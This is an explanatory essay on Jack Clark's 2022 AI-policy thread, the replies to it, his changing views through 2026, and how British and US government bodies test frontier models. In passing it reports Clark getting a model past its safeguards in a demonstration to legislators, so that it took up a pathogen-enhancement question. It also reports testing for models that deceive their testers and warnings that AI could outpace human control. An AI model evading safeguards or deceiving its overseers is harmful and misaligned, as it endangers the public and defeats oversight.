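# Jack Clark's August 2022 Twitter thread on AI policy

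## What Clark wrote in August 2022

On 6 August 2022, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, posted a long Twitter thread about AI policy. He argued that Western governments had fallen so far behind the technology that they did not know how to regulate it, and that a few companies would reshape society by default. He also thought that much of the work done in AI policy, his own profession, achieved very little.

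Clark came to policy from journalism. According to his website, he covered distributed systems, quantum computers and AI research for publications including The Register and Bloomberg Businessweek, and later became policy director of OpenAI. He left OpenAI in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic the next year. He also writes Import AI, a weekly newsletter on AI research, and was a founding member of the AI Index, a Stanford University project that publishes yearly statistics on the field. In *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, an interview recorded in February 2019 by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he called himself a translator and said he spent about half his time explaining technical trends to policymakers and others. He said that usually a lobbyist who spoke policy would confer with an engineer who spoke tech, and neither came away as well informed as they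 could have been.

In August 2022, ChatGPT was still almost four months from release. Large language models are programs that learn from vast amounts of text to continue whatever text a user gives them. Specialists had known about them since well before OpenAI described GPT-3 in 2020. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) listed models of about GPT-3's size from developers in the United States, Britain, China, South Korea and Israel. People in the field call the most capable general-purpose models at a given time frontier models. *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2022), given to a US Senate committee that September, put the cost of training one at millions to tens of millions of dollars.

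Western countries had almost no law aimed at such models. The European Commission had proposed an AI Act in April 2021, but the EU had not yet adopted it. The Act would be hard law, meaning binding, enforceable statutes and regulations. Britain leaned towards soft law, meaning guidelines, standards and voluntary commitments that shape conduct but that courts cannot directly enforce. Two weeks before the thread, Clark (2022), in *Import AI 298*, described a British policy paper in which regulators were asked to consider guidance or voluntary measures first, and to put "high risk concerns" ahead of hypothetical ones. He listed the second request under things that make you go "hmmm". In the United States, Congress had just passed the CHIPS and Science Act, with money for semiconductors and research. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was still drafting a voluntary framework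 for managing AI risk.

### The thread

Clark began the thread with "One like = one spicy take about AI policy." He had apparently promised 1,602 takes by the time Scott Alexander (2022) recommended the thread that month on the blog *Astral Codex Ten*. Clark (2022) wrote about 80, each the length of a tweet, in no particular order. The fullest public copy is in a third-party archive and may lack a few. The thread drew praise and some published replies.

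Clark gives no evidence for nearly all of what he says in the thread. He links to one paper, on a computer-vision system called YOLO, and cites no other source. His numbers are rhetorical. He writes that AI is progressing at "like 1000X the rate of gov capacity building", though neither rate has a standard unit of measurement, and he attributes "like 95%" of the immediate problems of AI policy to the question of who has power under capitalism, a figure not based on any count. A few posts make claims that readers can check against later events, including a forecast that AI-assisted malware would become far worse within a year or two and a judgement that China regulated some kinds of AI better than the West did. The rest is insider testimony. Clark had spent about six years at two of the companies he was describing, so he was well placed to know about them but also had a stake in the matter.

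### Why companies hold the power

The thread is scattered, but one can assemble an argument from it. The argument starts with the claim that companies build AI because building it takes money, which they have.

Most of the cost is compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run models. Clark was the last-named author of the earlier paper by Ganguli and colleagues, which found that the compute used in the largest AI experiments had grown more than 300,000-fold in about a decade, while universities' share of those experiments had dropped sharply. Around 2012 a graduate student trained AlexNet, then one of the largest AI systems, on a single desktop machine for a few thousand dollars, whereas GPT-3 cost several million dollars to train.

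The same paper gives a reason for companies to keep paying. A model's average error on its training task falls along a smooth, predictable curve as developers add compute, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), so a firm can roughly estimate what it will get before it spends anything. Particular abilities don't follow such a curve. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, while the 13-billion version got 8% and the 175-billion version got 80%. Results from the small models alone would have given little reason to expect 80%.

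The money matters politically because it buys compute. Clark wrote that anyone with a decent amount of compute can see the kinds of model that will be everywhere in three to five years, and so knows things that everyone else does not. Academics could rarely close this gap. The largest language models that were free to download were then 10 to 100 times smaller than the industry's, and researchers who wanted to study the bigger ones had to use a company's paid service. Clark expected the next generation of technologists to leave for the private sector for the same reason.

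The conclusion doesn't follow, because governments have money too. Ganguli and colleagues make this point by comparing the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, which cost about $5 billion to build, with a frontier model, which cost one to ten million dollars to train. Any rich country could have paid for a model at 2022 prices. Clark gives a better answer in another post, where he says that companies move quickly and have fewer stakeholders to satisfy. He called this "a societal failing". He also wrote that no Western government had a secret team building very large general models. So the public sector was absent from the frontier largely because no government had chosen to be there, which is a more hopeful explanation than the slogan's.

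### Why governments might not catch up

Political scientists use the term state capacity for a government's practical ability to do something, including its staff, money, skills, information and legal powers. Clark thought Western state capacity in AI was growing far too slowly, and he ranked this above any harm AI systems were then doing. He wrote that the "real danger" was that governments were "so unfathomably behind the frontier that they have no notion of how to regulate", and that it was unclear whether they could.

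The thread offers some evidence that governments lack the knowledge to act on AI, and some that they lack the ability. On the first problem, Clark reported that governments tend not to know how much they spend on AI, something he had tried for years to find out through the AI Index. He also said officials might have access to a frontier model and still learn nothing from it, because they had nobody to spend time exploring it with them. He advised them to "hire a Virgil," a reference to Dante's guide through hell. Money and recruitment could fix most of this lack of knowledge.

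Inability is harder to fix. Clark wrote that legislators were drafting rules whose enforcement depended on tests that did not exist, such as an accurate way to evaluate a system for fairness. Nobody can reliably predict what a larger model will be able to do, so its developer has to find any dangerous abilities between training and release. He called this "incredibly difficult" and "possibly intractable". If the people who built a model cannot say what it does, a well-staffed regulator will struggle too. This seems to be the strongest part of his case, since it would hold even if every official were competent and interested. It is a severe form of what legal scholars call the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than the law.

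Clark predicted from these two premises that, if current trends continued, people in the West would live in a "Libertarian Snowcrash wonderland where a small number of companies rewire the world". (*Snow Crash* is Neal Stephenson's 1992 novel about an America that private businesses have carved up.) He did not expect the industry to restrain itself. He wrote that many developers felt they were in a race, and guessed that half of them were trying to stop it, while some simply wanted to win. In his view, the people in charge had mostly got there by winning races, and AI organisations were gathering money and power with no clear incentive to give any up. Clark expected AI to make many things 100 to 1,000 times cheaper, which he thought was mostly great, but he warned that a tiny group that makes life-altering decisions for everyone else sometimes ends up at the guillotine.

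Clark's forecast of the "default" outcome holds only if governments stay slow after the effects of AI have become obvious to voters. He gave no real argument that they would, and relied instead on experience. He had spent years repeating that academia was losing to industry and that government capacity was withering, and everyone agreed with him but nothing happened.

### What he thought of the work

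Clark was just as critical of corporate AI policy teams. Many, he wrote, were a "second line of brand defense after the public relations team" and reacted to whatever looked bad. They had no engineers, so they had to bargain with other departments for help and mostly ended up rebranding existing projects. He wrote that when a big technology company suddenly seemed obsessed with an AI issue, it was usually responding to an internal campaign and trying to keep its staff.

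Clark said that some companies deliberately kept their policy staff away from their engineers. In support, he said that engineers at large firms regularly emailed him, an outsider, to ask for an introduction to their own policy teams. Even a few such requests are telling, though engineers who had no trouble reaching their policy teams would not have written to him. He advised engineers to bypass these arrangements and talk to policymakers directly, since no law forbids it.

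More seriously, Clark wrote that a "surprisingly large fraction" of AI policy work at big technology companies consisted of playing "follow the birdie" with governments, getting officials to look at one area of technical progress and away from another. He also wrote that some people who worked on frontier AI policy thought it legitimate to keep governments, especially the US government, almost entirely ignorant of how fast the frontier was moving, because they considered it safer for companies to manage alone. Clark said he disagreed with them. If he was right that such people existed and had influence, the industry had deliberately caused some of governments' ignorance, and more public money alone would not fix it.

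Clark saw much wasted effort outside the companies. He wrote that at most policy forums people read out canned statements, thanked one another for the diversity of views and left. Advocates who relied on rhetoric and qualitative interpretation lost their listeners' attention. People who argued from safety often failed to acknowledge that officials saw AI as a contest among nations, so officials did not listen. People worried about the long term tended to ignore or minimise the harms AI was already doing, which made it very hard to bring them into discussion with people focused on those harms.

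Clark wrote that policy proposals failed because they lacked detail. He called a "CERN for AI", an international laboratory modeled on the particle physics one, a "cute idea", then asked which agency would own it and how anyone would fund it over the long term. He thought norms and best practices work only on those with a reason to adopt them, such as a company that fears bad publicity, and that the hard problem was enforcement against everyone else. He also thought third-party audits, in which a body independent of the developer examines an AI system or company, were hard to establish, because setting up an auditor through government required public funding and most people able to found one privately preferred to work at an AI company.

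Clark names the AI Index, a few AI systems and China's Belt and Road investment programme, but no bill, lobbying campaign or company policy team. Readers therefore cannot look up the failures he had in mind and check whether they happened for the reasons he gives.

Clark was more concrete about what works, probably because he was describing his own habits. He claimed that a live demonstration of a real system has 100 times the impact of a polished memo, but that few people give one because they fear something will go wrong on stage. In a 2023 comment, he described showing Anthropic's model Claude to the Congressional AI Caucus and then deliberately getting past the model's safeguards, so that it played along when he asked how to make rabies airborne. He wanted the legislators to see how loose the safeguards were. His Senate testimony also contained a small demonstration. A footnote at the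 end disclosed that an Anthropic model had written the conclusion, apart from light edits.

Clark next discussed data, saying he spent 30% of his life turning figures from research papers into graphs because the best way to change policy was to "create facts, then push them into the discourse". For example, in the testimony he tried to persuade senators that China led in recognising the same person across different cameras, a kind of surveillance, by citing a finding that Chinese teams were behind 58% of the top papers on it. He also recommended being "wildly specific", staying on one issue for years, and finding the few people who combined vision with power and focus, which he said was half his job and one purpose of the thread.

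### Measurement and monitoring

His own issue was how governments measure and monitor AI. He had set out the plan a year earlier with Jess Whittlestone, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) argues that lack of information causes much of the pacing problem or makes it worse. Governments routinely track inflation and road traffic, but for AI they convened experts now and then, which was too slow.

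In the plan's name, "measurement" means gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, such as how much worse a face-recognition system performs on darker skin. "Monitoring" means repeating the measurement over time so that officials notice changes. The paper's main example is the 2018 Gender Shades project, in which two researchers found that commercial face-analysis systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types. NIST followed in 2019 with tests of more than a hundred face-recognition systems and 1,200 pages of supporting analysis. Both were occasional audits, but Whittlestone and Clark wanted such results continuously because companies keep updating their systems after release.

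They proposed that governments monitor new research as well as products. Officials could follow scores on standard tests, count publications by field and country, and estimate how much compute each notable result had used. Rising compute would give early warning of who might soon have a very capable model. Governments could hire outsiders for some of the work but should set the objectives and keep the core data themselves. Otherwise, they feared, companies would "mark their own work" and industry would steer the standards to its own advantage, a form of regulatory capture.

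The paper is specific, as Clark would later demand of others, but only up to a point. It suggests pilot projects, such as a national record of harms from AI, competitions to find weaknesses in widely used vision systems, and continuous tracking of who controls the talent, data and compute. It also identifies the most likely way for the plan to fail, which is that a government sets up a measurement body with no connection to anyone who makes decisions. It gives little detail on budgets and agencies, which it says will depend on the country.

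They also predicted what would happen if governments did not adopt something like this. Companies would exploit the gap to release technology that harmed third parties, and officials would lack the tools to respond. Releases would surprise policymakers and lead to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". The private sector would fund its own measurement schemes, which would serve narrow commercial interests.

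Whittlestone and Clark say in a footnote that governments should look only at what an ordinary customer could see, and should not seek privileged access to companies' internal information. This limit on the plan matters to the thread's argument because, if companies can see three to five years ahead, the most important facts are in models that no customer has yet used. Published research and compute estimates would reveal only some of this, so long as companies kept publishing.

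Less than eight weeks after the thread, Clark nevertheless asked the Senate committee to fund measurement and monitoring, more testing at NIST, and a National AI Research Resource that would give academics computing power close to what industry had. In 2023 he was still presenting the Whittlestone plan in meetings with policymakers.

### Where the thread pulls against itself

Clark wrote the eighty posts quickly, and some of them conflict. He says people talk so much about bias because it is fairly tractable: "you can make measures, you can assess, you can audit". Elsewhere he complains that policymakers wrongly presume they can measure fairness accurately. Both can be true if existing tests can expose a problem but aren't good enough to decide a legal case. If so, the measurements he and Whittlestone had proposed would be less useful for checking whether systems comply with regulation, which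 was one of the uses they had suggested.

Clark is also ambivalent about whether any of this can be changed. He writes that "you literally can't do anything about" who holds power under capitalism. Yet he spent his working life on remedies, and public computing for academics is an attempt to change who holds that power.

Clark calls policy "a gigantic random number generator", in which some chance event gives a politician a fixed opinion and wrecks a project that took years. He also says that people "wildly underestimate how much influence individuals can have", and offers himself as an example, saying he made a difference by turning up for years to talk about measurement. Both claims can be true. If the outcome of any one meeting is mostly chance, a person who attends all of them is more likely to be there when one goes well. But someone who had simply been lucky could give the same account,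 and Clark does not mention people who were equally persistent and got nowhere.

Clark calls AI policy anti-democratic because companies can pay teams to "turn up at meetings all the time" and slowly shift what counts as a reasonable opinion, which is hard for anyone who isn't paid to do it. His own approach to gaining influence relies on the same persistence, and Anthropic was paying him to follow it. He seems to have felt some discomfort about this, since he wrote that his influence was fun and that it also scared him.

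## The replies, and how Clark's own views changed

The two most substantial replies came out on 8 August 2022, two days after the thread. Adam Thierer, a technology-policy analyst who favours light regulation, thought lawmakers could not keep up with AI and should rely on other tools. Scott Alexander recommended the thread and asked whether people who fear AI ought to turn against the companies building it. Clark has since addressed both issues several times, and his answers are not all consistent with each other or with what he wrote in 2022.

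### Thierer's case for soft law

Thierer praised the thread in *Responses to Jack Clark's AI Policy Tweetstorm*, but objected that several of the problems it describes are common to many technologies. The objection is fair, since in most industries rich companies send more people to meetings than their critics do, and legislators often know little about what they regulate. If AI shares these problems, countries have decades of experience to draw on. But the objection doesn't apply to Clark's claim that nobody can reliably predict what a larger model will be able to do, because a carmaker, for example, has a fair idea of what next year's car will do.

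Thierer set out his alternative the same month on the Technology Liberation Front, a blog that opposes most regulation of technology. He began with the pacing problem, which he thought Congress made worse. Members of both parties wanted a federal law on driverless cars, and people predicted every year that one would pass, but opposition from unions and trial lawyers helped stop it. Attempts to pass a general privacy law had failed for at least a dozen years. Thierer saw no reason to expect AI legislation to do better, so he thought even people who want strict rules need a backup plan.

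His backup plan was soft law, modelled on privacy. American companies had hired privacy officers, a professional association with over 50,000 members by 2019 had trained them, and good practice had spread without a federal statute. He thought the same was happening in AI. A Swiss team had compared 84 sets of ethical principles and found them converging on five, including transparency and fairness. Scholars at Arizona State University had counted 634 soft-law programmes on AI from 2016 to 2019, and governments had started 36% of them.

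Clark wrote in the thread that norms work only on those with a reason to adopt them. Thierer answers this kind of complaint by arguing that hard law backs up soft law. The Federal Trade Commission can punish unfair and deceptive practices in any industry. Other agencies can investigate and recall cars, medical products and consumer goods, and the road-safety regulator was then examining Tesla's claims about "full self-driving". People who suffer harm can sue. Thierer preferred to treat developers as innocent until something went wrong, because rules written in advance also block useful experiments.

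This works well when AI is part of a product that some agency already oversees. An agency can recall a faulty driving system, but not a language model that thousands of people have downloaded. The power to punish deception mainly affects companies that have made promises, so a company indifferent to norms can reduce its risk by promising little. Lawsuits require someone to notice the harm and trace it to its source. Thierer was recommending something close to the system that Clark thought was failing. Clark had already complained that Western governments did almost nothing "beyond punishing infractions in a small number of products", and that many organisations therefore misbehaved and gambled that no one would notice.

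Clark and Thierer disagreed most about whether governments have to be slow. Thierer thought the lag was more or less permanent. Clark and Jess Whittlestone had argued in 2021 that much of it came from a lack of information that governments could pay to collect. Thierer's evidence from Congress shows that it rarely passes technology laws, not that such laws fail once passed, so it doesn't settle the disagreement.

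Thierer's views have not changed much. The Technology Liberation Front's list of his later work includes an August 2024 joint letter urging California's governor to consider vetoing SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models. According to a summary carried by the R Street Institute, the think tank where he works, experiments should go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat.

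### Whether to oppose the companies

In *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander asked readers to imagine that oil companies and environmental activists went to the same parties and thought of themselves as one "fossil fuel community". He thought AI worked like that. People worried about AI had helped to found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and two of the biggest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI. Some of his readers wanted to know why these people didn't fight the companies instead.

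Alexander thought the case for breaking the alliance between safety researchers and AI companies was "pretty slim", and he gave several reasons for caution. A campaign to shame the companies would most hurt the ones capable of shame and give the lead to firms that cared less. Using made-up dates, he asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) in 2040 or Facebook to build it in 2044. American regulation might slow every American company, but it wouldn't bind China. Safety researchers also depended on the companies for money and access to the newest models, and a fight might lead ordinary AI researchers to see safety researchers the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

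Alexander weakened this argument himself when he remarked that it was probably only a matter of time before Anthropic started building the dangerous thing it was founded to guard against. If careful companies end up like the others, keeping them in front is worth less. He also had a low opinion of AI policy as a field, though he respected the people in it. When he asked them what the plan was, they told him that somebody else was probably working on it, or that it might be a secret. Clark, who worked in AI policy himself, had said much the same.

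Katja Grace (2022), of the research group AI Impacts, answered Alexander's reasons that December in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She first objected to the idea that a race leaves no choice. In her model of an ordinary arms race, each of two players can spend one unit to build weapons, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other, so building is always the better move. She then supposed that any building carries a 50% chance of destroying everything both players own. On average, a player now loses one unit by building and nothing by waiting if the rival holds back, but six by building and ten by waiting if the rival builds. The best move is to do whatever the other player does, so two players who trust each other can both stop.

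The result depends on the numbers, as Grace says. With her payoffs, building against a rival who waits makes sense if the chance of disaster is below 45%, and building against a rival who builds makes sense up to 90%. If disaster counts as a loss of 100 units instead of ten, the first figure falls to about 8%, but the second stays at 90%, because a player who waits does nothing to prevent a disaster the rival may cause. So in this model, a cautious country has good reason to negotiate but little reason to stop alone. The case for stopping alone is stronger in Grace's more elaborate model, where safety research by one side partly protects the other. Under some plausible settings of that model, a player should put everything into safety even while the rival races.

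She thought people exaggerated how hard coordination is. Countries with different cultures have held back from human cloning without a treaty forcing them to, and American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year. She also denied that safety researchers would betray their alliance with the companies by asking for caution. Companies might punish them for it, but that would reflect the companies' power, and plenty of people outside the field could ask instead.

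Grace also responded to the objection that ignorant regulators would regulate badly, which bears directly on Clark's main worry. She argued that slowing a broad activity takes very little understanding, and that clumsy rules do it all the time by accident. If she is right, governments that don't know how to regulate AI could still slow it down, but they couldn't stop only the dangerous work without the knowledge Clark wanted them to have.

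Other responses were less substantial. Readers on Twitter praised the thread's candour, and someone reposted about twenty of the takes on a forum for effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good, but nobody commented there. On his blog New Savanna, Bill Benzon agreed with Clark that people use the term "AGI", artificial general intelligence, mainly to show that they belong to a group. He compared AGI to the North Star, which one can follow forever without reaching. But he disputed Clark's praise for *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argues that general methods using more computation always beat methods built on human knowledge. Benzon said researchers had built symbolic systems, which work by explicit rules and concepts, because much of human knowledge is itself symbolic. He thought the deep learning of 2022 could not handle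 symbols well enough. That judgement has held up poorly, since Clark reported in *Import AI 467* in 2026 that an OpenAI model had solved ten open problems in mathematics and computer science.

### Clark in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 Clark tried to follow his own advice to be specific. Britain had just set up a Foundation Model Taskforce, later renamed the AI Security Institute, with about £100 million. In *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?*, written in a personal capacity while on paternity leave, he ranked its possible jobs. First, it should be able to run and question any leading model, so that officials could check companies' claims. Next, it should test models for dangerous uses, drawing on classified information where that helped, and for signs that a model was deceiving its testers. He ranked reports on the state of the field much lower, calling them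 potentially "potemkin policy work", which feels like policy analysis to those who do it but changes little.

Clark's staffing plan calls for 15 to 20 people, most of them engineers and researchers. He wrote that industry would brainwash such a body if it had no technical staff. The plan makes the problem he complained about in 2022 look much easier to fix. If a team that small could tell a government what frontier models can do, the main obstacle was that governments hadn't hired one.

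He still thought evaluation was very hard. But he thought time was short, so he had dropped the 2021 plan's rule against seeking privileged access to companies, and now imagined a government letting a company release a model only if official experts tested it first. He expected that, by default, companies would carry out "mass regulatory capture" and quietly transfer power to themselves. He hoped for a "public option" for superintelligence, in which the public, academics and governments would have more say over how companies used it.

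Less than a year later, on the fifth anniversary of GPT-2, he was warning about the power of governments. OpenAI had released that language model in stages in 2019 because its staff, including Clark, feared misuse. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) wrote that the misuses they predicted had all happened, but later than expected, mostly with much better systems, and with milder effects. Holding the model back had also spurred other people to build copies. (He had made a similar point in the thread, saying that attempts to control AI invite a counter-response.) He estimated that a model that cost perhaps $100,000 to train in 2019 now cost $500 at most, and concluded that no one can control a technology whose price falls that fast.

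From this he concluded that people should support a few measures that make sense in any future and avoid building policy around one frightening forecast. He also argued that "policy is a ratchet", because governments don't return powers once they have them. He therefore disagreed with proposals to require a licence for developing AI, make it harder to release large open models, pause development worldwide, or create new bureaucracies that companies must satisfy before release. His cautionary example was the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its apparent effect on reactor building.

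The argument about price is weaker than it looks. It shows that control over any given model is temporary, but a few companies with enormous computers still produce the newest models at any time, and a cautious government may want only a delay of several years. The ratchet is also a tendency with exceptions. In 1978 Congress voted to abolish the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had set American air fares for decades. Clark's point about confidence is better. He had belonged to a group that was sure of its forecasts but wrong about their timing, and he saw the same certainty in 2024.

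Clark still wanted governments to monitor what AI could do and how it spread, as OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement had already proposed. At the end he conceded that if the technology kept improving as he expected, "significant regulatory actions" might be necessary. When the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, included Clark's doubts in a newsletter section on criticisms of Anthropic, a reader complained that it had left out his support for other policies. The reader was right, though monitoring was the only policy Clark backed there with confidence, and it would have constrained Anthropic much less than a licence would.

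### Clark in 2025 and 2026

Clark told Politico in March 2025, in an interview quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that he and Anthropic would be "more forthright" about how fast powerful AI was coming. The next month, in *Import AI 410*, Clark (2025) gave a different account of why governments do so little. The essay's title, "Eschatological AI Policy Is Very Difficult", refers to people who go into AI policy because they think AI could end the world. Clark asked them to picture a senior official who is already dealing with a war, inflation and terrorist plots when an earnest young person with a PhD announces that something like a god will arrive in two years.

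Every option has a drawback for this official. Export controls anger a large industry. A new institute takes staff from other work. If the official negotiates voluntary commitments, the companies have more people and better information, and critics then say that industry has captured the government. New laws use up political favours and invite years of hostile scrutiny. Even if the official succeeds completely, most voters will never have heard of the disaster that was prevented.

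In 2022 Clark had put most of the blame on ignorance. Here the official may be well informed and still have good reasons to do nothing. That helps to explain why everyone agreed with him for years and nothing happened, which the thread left unexplained. It is also a problem for his own programme of measurement, because better facts don't by themselves make any of these choices easier.

By October he was looking to voters. In a speech at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley, published in *Import AI 431* (2025), he compared humanity to a child who turns on the bedroom light and finds that the shapes in the dark are real creatures. He said that he was "deeply afraid", that AI systems were beginning to write useful parts of the code for their successors, and that Anthropic's latest model showed more signs of knowing that it was an AI. In the thread he had written that raising such problems in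 public was like signing up "to be pelted with rotten vegetables", but he was now doing so. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #138 Part 2*, called the speech "sincere, excellent", while David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, attacked it.

Clark's practical advice was to talk less about the technology and listen more to others, including unions, social groups and religious leaders. He said the public should make companies disclose information about the things people are anxious about. "Force us to share economic data," he said, and he asked for the same pressure over mental health and over AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. He expected a crisis that would give politicians cover for much bolder measures, and he wanted a disclosure system in place before then. This differs sharply from his earlier approach, when he spent half his job looking for a few powerful people with vision. It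 also partly answers his old complaint that AI policy is anti-democratic. A sceptic could ask why Anthropic needed to be forced to share data it was free to publish.

His remarks in 2026 suggest an answer: no company wants to go first. *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (Inskeep and Al-Waheidi, 2026) reported his view for NPR in September. In such a problem, everyone would gain if all held back, but anyone who holds back alone loses. Clark had described a version of this problem in 2022, when he wrote that antitrust law discouraged companies from cooperating.

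He had also become more worried about where the race was heading. When pressed in a conversation recorded by Wisdom of Crowds, he named 2028 as the year AI might begin designing its own successors. According to The News International's *Anthropic's Jack Clark calls for ability to slow down AI progression* (2026), he said in June that society could slow AI down and needed a regulatory framework, like the one the twentieth-century oil boom eventually had. In October the Deccan Chronicle carried an AFP report, *Anthropic Co-Founder Renews Call For Robust Regulation of Frontier AI* (2026), in which he said that President Trump opposed the idea of regulation and China did not. He had already thought in 2022 that China was ahead of the West on regulation.

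Clark made his clearest statement on slowing down when about 1,337 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In *Import AI 467*, he called statements like this "an essential prerequisite" for dealing with such problems, and wrote that some levels of intelligence might be too dangerous to pursue for now. In the 2022 thread, he had written that the most robust solutions seemed to require measures such as full information-sharing between the United States and China and monitoring of the software on every computer, and added, "Pretty hard to do!" He now wanted people to start work on something of that kind.

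This reverses much, but not all, of what he wrote in 2024. The employees asked for the means to slow AI, and a government could build those without ordering a halt. Clark changed his view because AI that improves itself now seems close, whereas in 2024 it was one forecast among many. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made a related argument that stronger policies were hard to design or win support for before AI's radical effects had appeared. Clark remains unsure when self-improvement will arrive. In the same newsletter, he described an experiment in which AI agents tackled the research questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' human authors graded the results "reject" and "strong reject", which he took as a sign that self-improvement might come later than he feared.

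Clark has said less about how hard it is to take power back once it has been granted. An international body able to hold back every frontier developer would have far more power than the licensing offices he objected to in 2024, and he does not explain in his endorsement how anyone would take that power back.

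## Whether governments have caught up with AI

In 2022, Clark worried that governments did not know how to regulate AI and perhaps could not learn. He did not distinguish between knowing what the models can do, having legal power over them, and having the means to enforce rules. Since then, a few governments have learned a great deal about what the models can do, and their legal powers have grown unevenly. His complaint is still most accurate about enforcement.

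### What governments know

Britain has gone furthest. In 2023 Clark drew up a plan for the taskforce that is now the AI Security Institute. The institute reports funding of £66 million a year, priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing and more than 100 technical staff. Clark had asked for 15 to 20 people. The institute's senior staff include people who led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although Clark thought in 2022 that most people able to run an auditing body would rather work at an AI company. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with drawing top technical staff into government on lower pay.

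The institute showed most clearly what it can do in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model the company kept from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws. According to News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access, and it released its findings six days after the announcement. Its testers had Mythos attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from the first break-in to full control. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders watching it, so the result doesn't show that Mythos could take over a well-guarded one.

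Clark had called finding dangerous abilities between training and release "possibly intractable". This was too pessimistic about abilities that testers already know to look for. Testing for abilities nobody has thought of is harder, and even tests for known ones can miss what a model can do. In July the institute warned that tests run with little compute can understate a model's cybersecurity abilities, MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reported. A model that fails may only have needed more compute. The institute advised readers to consider how much compute was used when interpreting any estimate of cyber risk.

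The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST in the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In June a House committee voted unanimously for a bill authorising $20 million a year, which Congress would still have to fund. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew what the center's work would cost. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* described 2027 funding for science agencies as still unsettled, with a stopgap law due to run out on 11 December.

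The centre has had better access to models than its budget would suggest. It signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, which helps testers find out whether a model could carry out a dangerous request that it would otherwise refuse.

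Much less of this knowledge now reaches anyone outside the executive branch. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), by November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and its staff were reporting to the White House. Whittlestone and Clark had feared that a measurement body would be cut off from decision-makers, but the American centre is now so close to them that outsiders have reason to doubt its independence.

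Britain's weakness is that its AI Security Institute cannot compel a company to hand over a model. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until American agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an official's explanation to Politico: "Because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld a model called Mythos 5.1. The administration relented seventeen days later, so the practical damage may have been small. But a rich country with probably the best government testers in the world had lost access to frontier models because of a request to two foreign companies.

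Clark's phrase "unfathomably behind" does not describe the British or US government in 2026. Both can test leading models before their public release, which the 2021 plan did not ask for. But some of what they have learned is bad news. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), sent by the institute's directors on 29 November, described companies using AI to build their next models. The prime minister read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day, and *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes the transcript. The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. The institute also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems, according to *Britain’s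 Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

The gap in knowledge between governments and companies has narrowed a lot, at least for two governments. There is still a wide gap between what anyone knows and what a safe decision would require, and hiring more officials will not be enough to close it. Companies also know things about their work that they don't share. At the same hearing, Liam Byrne, an MP, complained that Clark's own company, Anthropic, had recently redacted much of what an outside evaluator published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

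### What power they have

The September episode also counts against Clark's description of companies doing as they liked while governments looked on. In 2026 the White House asked two of the leading companies to change what they were doing, and they did. It had also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of its GPT-5.6 model, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report from July. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was deciding which companies and other organizations could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the White House approves private companies' releases.

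If CNBC's sources are right, the American government has considerable power over frontier AI but very little law governing it. A company that gets an informal request has no published standard to meet and no obvious way to appeal, and the public cannot see what worried the officials. Officials can also drop the request two weeks later, as they did with Britain. Clark's phrase "Libertarian Snowcrash wonderland" seems a poor description of this arrangement.

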